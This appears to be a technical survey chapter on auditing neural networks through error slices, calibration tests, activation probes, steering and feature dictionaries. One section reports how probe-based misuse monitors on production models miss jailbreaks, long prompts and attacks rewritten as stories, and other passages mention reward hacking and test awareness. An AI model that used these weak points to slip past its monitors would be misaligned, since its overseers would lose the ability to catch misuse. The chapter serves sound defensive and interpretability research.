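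The auditing model received a compressed version of each image from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, but no labels for gender or skin tone. In the first round, the highest-scoring images showed women of different skin tones. After one correction, they showed only women with darker skin. The researchers displayed just a few images per round, but the error rates support their interpretation. After five rounds, the error rate for women with darker skin had fallen to 12.5%.

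### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery searches directly for slices, which are sets of examples that share some property, where the model does much worse than average. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of networks that rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and so miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain yet. An unintended dependency can therefore show up as a failure on one combination of features, just as a missing interaction does, and the auditor can't tell from the residuals alone which fault it is.

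Domino first places each image in the embedding space of CLIP, where images and texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then fits a mixture of clusters jointly to the embeddings, the true labels and the model's predictions, so that each cluster tends to contain similar images with the same kind of error. To name a cluster, it subtracts the average embedding for the most common class from the cluster's average embedding and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the difference.

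The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had built, in each of which a classifier did badly on a known slice. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Since Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, an empty result is weak evidence that a model has none, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security".

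Later methods use language models to suggest what the errors have in common. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind the errors, and a language model turns these sentences into hypotheses. *GH-ESD* (2025) locates the hypothesised failures in regions of the image and then tests them statistically. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects that methods like Domino rely on outside models unconnected to the audited network's logic.

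But the network's own activations are not always the better choice. For the classifiers that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on natural images, slices found from the classifier's activations were nearly 15 percentage points less precise than slices found from CLIP embeddings. The gap was much smaller for slices caused by a correlation, as with the chest drains. This makes sense because a network that relies on drains has to represent them, but it may not retain a relevant property that it ignores. In the face experiment, auditing with activations also left a higher error rate among women with darker skin (13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer). Activations are a natural place to look for unintended dependencies, but they may lack one of the features involved in a missing interaction.

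Rules about individual neurons are also likely to cover only part of a group. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to find neuron patterns that indicate a named feature (*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*). Their best rules were correct about 99% of the time, but on average they identified only 60% of the handwritten digits and 46% of the tissue images that had the feature.

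Singla, Nushi and colleagues, in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, took features from a second network, trained to resist small changes to its input. People can visualise the features of such networks more easily. For each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large image collection, the researchers selected the 20 features most informative about errors and fitted a decision tree of at most three levels. The audited network misclassified 31% of purses overall, but 42% of those where a "buckle" feature was weak, and this group contained 64% of the errors on purses. The researchers counted a rule if its error rate was at least 10 percentage points above the class average and it covered more than a fifth of the class's errors. For a standard network, the trees usually found such a rule in about 60% of classes or more.

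Deeper trees scored better, but this is weak evidence of interactions between features. The score is the average error rate of the tree's groups, weighted by each group's share of the errors, and splitting a group can never lower the score on the images used to grow the tree. The purse rule is also only a correlation, since purses without buckles may differ from other purses in shape or material.

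### Applying this to language models

Free text has no obvious residual. Because it is often unclear whether generated text is "incorrect", *BehaviorBox* (2025) instead looks for texts on which one language model does better than another. Other researchers use tasks with right and wrong answers, take the model's confidence as the prediction, and define the residual as correctness (1 or 0) minus confidence.

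*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pattern in a model's errors that overall statistics can hide. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of its answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. But all the wrong answers come from confusing minutes with hours. The residual is −0.8 for each of these and +0.2 for every other answer, so anyone who can recognise the time conversions can predict the errors.

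Their test multiplies the residuals of two answers to different prompts by each other and by a similarity score k, then averages the product over all pairs. If similar answers tend to have errors in the same direction, the average is positive. Suppose k is 1 for two answers of the same kind (both time conversions or both something else) and 0 otherwise. The average is then 0.2²·0.8² + 0.8²·0.2² ≈ 0.051. If k is the same for all pairs, the average is zero and the test detects nothing. Like the class C, k therefore determines which errors the test can detect, and a negative result applies only to those errors.

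Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within every group. Suppose half the medical answers have a confidence of 0.9, half have 0.7, and 80% of each half are correct. The errors cancel across the group, so the model satisfies multiaccuracy but not multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictors of hallucination, safety violations and reward hacking. The groups can be prompt topics, and the predictor takes the model's chain of thought as input along with its answer.

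Someone still has to supply the groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) give this in *MCGrad* as one reason companies made little use of earlier multicalibration methods. Their method is now part of hundreds of production models at Meta.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for miscalibration without predefined groups. They train a map that places inputs with similar residuals near each other, then average the residuals in each neighbourhood. Because the map could otherwise isolate every example and reproduce the noise, they penalise neighbourhoods that are too small. They tested 12 base language models (before any chat training) on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the calibration error in the worse of the two discovered regions (one overconfident, one underconfident) exceeded the overall error by at least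 0.06. That region contained 41% of the test examples on average. When they averaged over neighbourhoods in the models' raw activations instead, they mostly saw general overconfidence. The method doesn't explain why a model is miscalibrated in the regions it finds.

People can help define a group. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, noticed that GPT-5 named Montreal as further north than London, and suspected that it associates cold places with the north. Their method uses an algorithm to pick further examples and a person to confirm whether they fit the same pattern. They tested it on toxic comments, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", a small neural network recognised members of the group with 85.8% accuracy after training on 250 labels out of 12,504. A simpler classifier reached 81.0%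 with 3,500 labels on raw activations, and 83.0% with 1,000 labels on features from a dictionary. Groups with characteristic vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to recognise. The experiment shows that a few labels can outline a group, but all these groups were known in advance, so it did not test whether the method can discover new ones.

### Chance findings and wrong labels

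A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. If an auditor tests each pair at the usual 5% level, about 25,000 will look significant even if the errors are random.

Suppose the auditor of the film-review classifier had only 1,000 examples, 10 of them containing both "not" and "good", and the classifier got 6 of those 10 wrong. At an error rate of 6%, it would get 6 or more wrong by chance about once in 125,000 times. That is convincing if the auditor suspected "not good" beforehand. But among half a million equally rare pairs, about four would look this bad by chance. The auditor can test the worst pairs on new reviews, or on sentences written to contain them.

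More data helps, and the amount needed grows slowly with the number of tests. In Kim and colleagues' bound, the number of examples for each round grows with log|C|/α². Testing all pairs instead of the 1,000 single features raises the logarithm from 6.9 to 13.1, which roughly doubles the first term of the bound. Halving α quadruples the requirement, so auditing small groups takes much more data.

A single overall test avoids the problem of counting pairs. When Dey and colleagues ran theirs on data without hidden errors, it raised a false alarm in 4.9 to 5.9% of cases, close to the intended 5%. A version with a learned similarity score reached 6.3%. The test treats all answers to one prompt as a single observation because they often share the same mistake and so aren't independent evidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar checked their search by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels,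 which shows how much structure it finds in noise.

None of these checks detects wrong labels. If annotators misread sarcastic reviews, a correct classifier will appear to make a cluster of errors on those reviews, and the cluster will reappear in every new sample they label. For one of the three types of slice in the Domino experiments, the researchers deliberately mislabeled between 1% and 30% of the examples. If the classifier misreads sarcasm the same way the annotators do, the residuals are zero and don't reveal the failure. Language models that grade answers can cause both problems, so an auditor should have people relabel some examples inside any cluster found and some outside it.

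### Dependencies that cause no errors

A network can also rely on the wrong feature and still answer correctly, as with the metal token in the chest X-rays. Combinations of features that never occur in the labelled data have no residuals to examine. An auditor has to create new inputs to find faults of either kind.

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) does this with an image generator whose internal controls each change mainly one property, such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Its tool, DETECT, uses derivatives to find the controls to which the audited network is most sensitive. It then changes one control at a time and counts the control as influential if the network's logit for the target class falls by more than 40%. Such a fall need not change the network's answer, so the test can find a dependency without finding an error. A vision-language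 model then judges whether the change affected the property the network is supposed to recognise.

The researchers compared two networks that detect glasses on faces, with accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17%. For the first network, 65% of the influential controls were relevant to the task, compared with 41% for the second. The first network also responded to eyebrow height and clothing, and the second to face width and lighting. Heat maps, the older method in the comparison, mostly highlighted the area around the eyes, so they didn't show whether a network was responding to glasses or eyebrows.

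The vision-language model determines what counts as intended here, and its classifications are open to dispute. For the first network, it lists the style of the frames as irrelevant, though some people would consider that part of recognising glasses. The controls are also imperfectly separated, so changing the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses. DETECT changes one control at a time, so it doesn't measure interactions. An auditor who suspects that a network handles glasses badly only in dim light would need four versions of each face, with and without glasses in bright and dim light, to compute the second difference.

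## Probing activations for a suspected variable

An auditor who already suspects a property can look for it inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from activations. DETECT changes the input instead.

### Building a probe

Suppose a company screens CVs with a language model, and an auditor wants to know whether the model encodes the applicants' gender. The auditor collects 2,000 CVs from people who have stated their gender, half of them women. The auditor then runs each CV through the model and records the activation at one layer, usually at the last token or averaged over all tokens. On 1,600 of the CVs, the auditor fits a linear classifier:

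p = σ(w·x + b).

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. Fitting chooses w and b to make p close to 1 for women and close to 0 for men. Test accuracy is the fraction of the other 400 CVs that the probe classifies correctly.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (1, 1) for women and (−1, −1) for men, and both groups are normally distributed around their averages, with a variance of 1 in the first number and 4 in the second. The best weights are then w = (2, 0.5), with b = 0. The first number gets more weight because it is less noisy. A CV with activation (0.8, −0.4) scores 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% probability that the applicant is a woman. This probe is right for about 87% of new CVs.

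If most nurses in the sample are women, the probe may have reached 87% by detecting occupation, so the auditor should balance the occupations first. Even then, people often take a high score as evidence for three different claims: the information is present in the activations, the network represents it in a simple form, and the network uses it.

### Presence and simple form

It is easy to show that a variable is present in a network's activations, but we learn little from this. If a CV mentions a women's football team, a probe can recover gender from the early layers simply because they keep most of the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe can learn any task from it. Probes can even succeed on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues describe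 a chess experiment in which probes on a network with random weights scored 0.89 for castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number.

The harder question is how much of the work the probe did itself. Hewitt and Liang test this with control tasks. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They define

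selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech in a simple form. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

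The control labels should preserve whatever shortcut the auditor suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will correct a direct answer. Earlier positions succeed more often, so its control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. In the CV audit, shuffling the gender labels within each occupation would show how accurate a probe could be using occupation alone.

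Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations encode which word is present, so a representation can make the random labels easy to predict too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

A probe can also easily read a property that makes up very little of the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the probe by predicting the activations from named properties. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, ordinary probes could read speech sounds from the top layers, but these sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing the activations.

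### Removing the property

To find out whether the network uses a property, the auditor has to intervene. One way is to remove the property from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. The obvious method subtracts the part of x that lies along the probe's weights:

x − (w·x / w·w) w.

In the example, removing one probe's direction isn't enough, because the two groups' averages still differ by (−0.35, 1.41) and a new probe reaches about 65% accuracy. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore keeps training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance.

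LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. It relies on the fact that fitting a linear probe gains nothing over a constant guess exactly when the groups' average activations are equal. LEACE makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that achieves this. In the example, the difference between the averages is d = (2, 2), and the formula is

x − (w·x / w·d) d.

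It moves both averages to (0, 0). The probe's weights still determine how much to subtract, but the subtraction is along the direction of the difference between the groups' averages.

The auditor then runs the screening model with the edited activations. If the gap in scores between equally qualified men and women shrinks, the model was using something that the edit removed. That could be a property correlated with gender, such as part-time work. Removing a random direction of the same size shows whether any edit would have had this effect. If the gap doesn't change, the network may be using a nonlinear trace of gender that survived the edit, or later layers may be recovering gender from other positions.

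Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues that closely resembles the CV case. A classifier had learned to predict people's professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person read descriptions of 67 features from a feature dictionary and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off 55 random features didn't change it. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on gender, though the experiment didn't compare this edit with removing a single gender direction.

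### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If adding the gender direction changes an applicant's score, the later layers respond to that direction. A large multiple can produce activations that never occur naturally, so the auditor should also look for effects at sizes that do.

The choice of direction also matters for steering. Steering along w = (2, 0.5) changes the first number four times as much as the second, while steering along d changes both equally. If the later layers depend mainly on the second number, the probe's weights are a poor choice. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested whether steering could make models report a blue triangle instead of a red square without affecting their reports of other objects. Directions from plain probes succeeded 0–2% of the time, while directions from the average activations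 for each object succeeded 78.1% of the time for Qwen and 75.3% for Gemma. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

### Where accuracy and use came apart

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on balanced brackets, where researchers can compute the relevant variables exactly. Probes could read nesting depth and the distance between brackets, even on unfamiliar kinds of input, but ablating the directions those probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

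Larger models can also encode information that has little effect on their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between a concept and its parent category. All four models encoded these relations linearly, but in Qwen3 14B the directions only weakly affected the predicted words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features of Llama-3.2-1B feed a probe and which feed the model's output. Ablating the features that fed only the probe changed the probe's score for three of four concepts but flipped none of the model's outputs.

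Probes can still help locate the features that affect a model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) started from a probe for truthfulness. Editing the dictionary features best aligned with the probe's weights rarely changed the model's behaviour. When they also considered how active each feature was, the edits flipped behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as with alignment alone.

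In an audit for missing interactions, a variable that a probe can recover but the model fails to use is itself a finding. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. A probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. The model had the information but failed to use it, much as CLIP fails to use the word "no".

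### Probing for a conjunction

Suppose the screening model penalises career breaks, but only for women. An auditor's probe for "woman and career break" could be nearly perfect even if the network never combines the two properties. If the activation contains one direction for A (woman) and another for B (career break), each with a value of 0 or 1, then the rule A + B > 1.5 picks out the conjunction without any interaction.

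A fairer test compares two classifiers that detect the conjunction of A and B on new CVs. The first uses the whole activation, and the second uses only the scores of separate probes for A and B. If the first does no better than the second, the test gives no evidence that the network represents the conjunction separately.

XOR, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, is a harder target. If A and B take the values −1 and +1, XOR is true exactly when their product is −1. If the activation only adds the two directions, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Linear probes can therefore read both factors perfectly at one layer and still miss their product, which the network may not compute until a later layer.

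The auditor can also check this without a probe, by taking the second difference of the average activations:

m(1,1) − m(1,0) − m(0,1) + m(0,0).

This vector is zero if the effects of the two properties only add. With equal numbers of examples for the four combinations, the average activations for "XOR true" and "XOR false" differ by half this vector. If the vector is zero, a fitted linear XOR probe does no better than a constant guess.

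XORs may be readable everywhere in real models, which complicates probing for them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that directions for the XOR of input features are common. This may depend on the model and the features. In the online discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one researcher described combining the speaker's name with the sentiment of product reviews. Probe accuracy was above 90% for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR, which is no better than an additive rule can do. Another participant suggested that XORs become readable through interference, because a network computes A slightly differently when B is present. A readable XOR would then be a by-product that no later layer uses, so a conjunction probe needs the same removal and steering tests as any other probe.

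XOR directions can also make probes for single properties unreliable. If no CV in the probe's training set has a career break, then "woman" and "exactly one of woman and career break" have identical labels. On CVs with breaks, their labels are opposite. *Compressed Computation* offers a reason why most probes still work. In its toy model, a probe needs much larger weights to read the XOR, and the usual penalty on large weights discourages this. But auditors should still train probes on examples with both values of any property that might matter.

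### When the probe finds nothing

A score at chance level shows only that this kind of probe, with this much data, found nothing at this layer and position. The network may compute the property later, store it at another token, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share one dimension. For instance, the network could store f1 − f2, where neither feature is ever negative. Setting negative values to zero recovers f1 almost perfectly, since f2 is usually zero, but the best linear probe accounts for only half of f1's variance.

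Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the claim that a network stores features as directions from the claim that a linear map can read them back. Reading features back linearly requires more width than storing them as directions. According to Shi and colleagues, the width needed for linear reading grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once, while nonlinear methods can work with roughly linear growth. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that when features outnumber dimensions, linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts.

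A null result is more informative if the same procedure succeeds on a comparable property. If the auditor can read "has a driving licence" from the network's activations on the same CVs with the same number of labels, but not gender, then a simple linear encoding of gender at that layer is unlikely. The network could still discriminate by encoding gender nonlinearly, or by using correlated properties such as hobbies without representing gender.

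### Probes as monitors in deployed models

A monitor only has to detect a property, so the network need not use it, but the correlation the probe relies on must hold on new kinds of input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest averages a linear score over all tokens. None of the three probes below was trained on long prompts.

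| Test set | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
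| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The collapse on long prompts comes from averaging scores over every token. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and all others score −1, a 400-token prompt averages +0.5, but a 900,000-token prompt averages almost exactly −1. The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the signal. One probe that took the highest score of any single token missed no long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts.

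The new design did little to improve detection of attacks rewritten as stories, and the rolling-window probe still missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave the combination a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

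Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), similarly uses a linear probe to screen every exchange. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. On real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The first-stage probe can flag far more, because its flags only send an exchange to the second stage.

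More training data also helps. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent probe on over a million labelled passages from agents' work sessions. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. At the same thresholds, it detected only 78.7% of harmful requests in an outside test set of isolated prompts. In a replay of recorded attacks, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded undetected for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours. These figures may be optimistic because the attackers hadn't been able to adapt to the probe. A language model produced the labels, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both the training and the test.

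### Probes compared with feature dictionaries

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders, which learn feature dictionaries without labels, would make better detectors when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no properties. For each, they picked the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to them. They then tested whether adding this classifier to a set of five standard methods improved results when they used validation data to choose among the methods.

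With plenty of data, the dictionary performed best on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. It brought no average gain when training data was scarce, with as few as two examples, or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons using deliberately wrong labels or shifted test inputs, an ordinary linear probe did better on average than the dictionary. The dictionary's features had readable descriptions. A classifier for the phrase "living room" included a feature for scientific equipment, and keeping only the most relevant feature raised the classifier's AUC on shifted data by 0.024. However, simple methods could provide many of the same insights.

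Supervised methods also outperformed dictionary features in other comparisons. Shi and colleagues report this result for five supervised methods used to detect 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. On chess positions, linear probes scored 0.98 at reconstructing the board, while the best dictionaries scored 0.85. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team, similarly reports that a simple steering vector was the best way to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested.

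All these comparisons start from a named concept with labelled examples, which is the situation probes are designed for. They don't test how well either method finds a concept nobody has named. For example, the screening model might mark down applicants who list both a rural school and an unpaid internship. An auditor with accurate probes for gender, age and ethnicity wouldn't detect this, even by probing every combination of the three, because none of the probes covers schools or internships.

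## Listing a network's variables without labels

A feature dictionary needs no labels, so it can find a property nobody thought to probe for, such as whether a school is rural. The auditor runs the network on a large body of text, stores the activations, and trains a second, much simpler network to reconstruct each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. These directions are the candidate variables, and the auditor names them afterwards.

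### Three kinds of feature dictionary

The basic kind is the sparse autoencoder. For an activation x, it computes the strength of feature i as

f_i = max(0, e_i·x + c_i)

and approximates the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i.

The reading direction e_i and the constant c_i determine when feature i is active. The writing direction d_i, which has length 1, is what the feature contributes to the approximation, and b is a constant vector. A dictionary for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers may have tens of thousands of features or more. Training minimises the average of

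|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction residual. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, with a weight λ that the auditor chooses. If λ were zero, the dictionary could use thousands of features for every activation, too many for anyone to interpret. Instead of using this penalty, many newer dictionaries keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero.

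A transcoder uses the same formula for f_i but has a different target. It reads the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its loss is

|MLP(x) − ŷ|² + λ Σ f_i, with ŷ = b + Σ f_i d_i.

A sparse autoencoder feature describes part of an activation, while a transcoder feature describes a step of the computation. The transcoder feature's reading direction picks up something from the residual stream, and its writing direction shows what the MLP adds in response. Attention needs a different design because it moves information between positions. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trained separate dictionaries for GPT-2's queries and keys, the vectors whose dot product determines how strongly one position attends to another. About 10 to 20 features were active per token. Dictionaries like these could describe the match between positions that the "Aunt Sally" graph left out.

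A crosscoder reads several layers at once. Each feature has one strength but a separate reading and writing direction for every layer l:

f_i = max(0, Σ_l e_i,l·x_l + c_i),

and the loss is

Σ_l |x_l − x̂_l|² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l |d_i,l|.

The writing directions can have any length here, so the charge includes their lengths. A property that stays in the residual stream for twenty layers would show up as twenty features in twenty sparse autoencoders, whereas a crosscoder can represent it as one. (The x_l can also come from two versions of a model, which makes crosscoders useful for comparing them.)

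None of these losses depends on whether a feature means anything to a person or whether the network uses it, so the auditor has to test both.

### Naming the features

To name a feature, an auditor or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes a description. They can also use the output tokens that the feature's writing direction makes more likely.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of single neurons in three ways that also work for dictionary features. First, a judge model read only the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Second, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, which repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Third, a model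 wrote new texts from the description, and these made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test easy. If a description wrongly matches 5% of passages and the neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, about 98% of the passages that match the description don't activate the neuron. Passages that nearly match the description make the test harder. For a "women's football team" feature, the auditor could use passages about men's teams or women's hockey.

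Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score for a description is therefore weak evidence that training found a variable of the network, unless the auditor runs a control showing that near-random directions score worse.

### Splitting and absorption

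A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the CV-screening model, a small dictionary might have one feature for career breaks, and a large one might have separate features for parental leave, sick leave, travel and redundancy. Even if the narrower features are all accurate, splitting can hide a large effect, because auditors usually rank features by their effect and read only the top of the list. A single career-break feature that lowered the average score by 0.6 points would stand out, but twelve features that each lower it by 0.05 might all rank too low to be read. Auditors can guard against this by grouping features with similar writing directions and ablating each group together.

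Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, u for "woman" and v for "women's football team". A woman's CV that doesn't mention the team has activation u, and one that does has u + v. A dictionary with the features u and v can rebuild both activations exactly, and so can one with the features u and (u + v)/√2. For the team CV, the first dictionary needs both features and has a penalty of 2λ. The second needs only one feature and has a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours it. Its "woman" feature has the reading direction u − v, which gives 1 for the CV without the team and 0 for the team CV.

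The "woman" feature is inactive for every applicant who mentions the team, although u is still in her activation. An auditor who switches the feature off sees no change in these applicants' scores and may conclude that the model ignores their gender. The feature's description doesn't reveal this, because the passages where the feature is most active are about women, and nobody reads the passages where it is inactive. A probe for gender would reveal the gap, but only an auditor who already suspected gender would use one. Without labels, the auditor can look for features with overlapping writing directions. In this example, the cosine between u and (u + v)/√2 is 0.71.

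### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

An auditor can still use a dictionary despite these faults. One way is SHIFT, the method behind the profession experiment mentioned earlier. Marks and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), where they trained a linear classifier on a small language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman.

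The researchers then tested the classifier on balanced data, with men and women in both professions. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

To repair the classifier, they estimated how much each dictionary feature affected its output, which left 67 features to check. A person read the texts that activated each one and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered agreement with gender to 54.0%. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations, still with the original biased labels, raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

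The repair needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses, which the researchers used only to measure the result. Because the person judged each feature by its relevance to the task, the method could also remove a shortcut that nobody had predicted. It relied on accurate enough descriptions and a list short enough for one person to read. If a "hospital ward" feature had absorbed part of the direction for "woman", the person would have had no reason to remove it.

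### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons looked unreadable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls two results from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still hold that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context.

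Cammarata now argues that better tools and newer models have overturned it. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats.

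Tigges and colleagues, also at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs ("experts"), and a router picks a few for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

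Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the fourth Gospel's author. An auditor who reads only the texts that activate this neuron would call it polysemantic, even though it adds the same word each time. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could still add different things on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap may also have missed contributions that no single word expresses, because they translated the neurons' outputs into words with the Jacobian lens, described below.

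The most detailed objection concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models showed the same pattern, though the number grew only 1.4-fold in Granite. Goodfire had also left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert is counted, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

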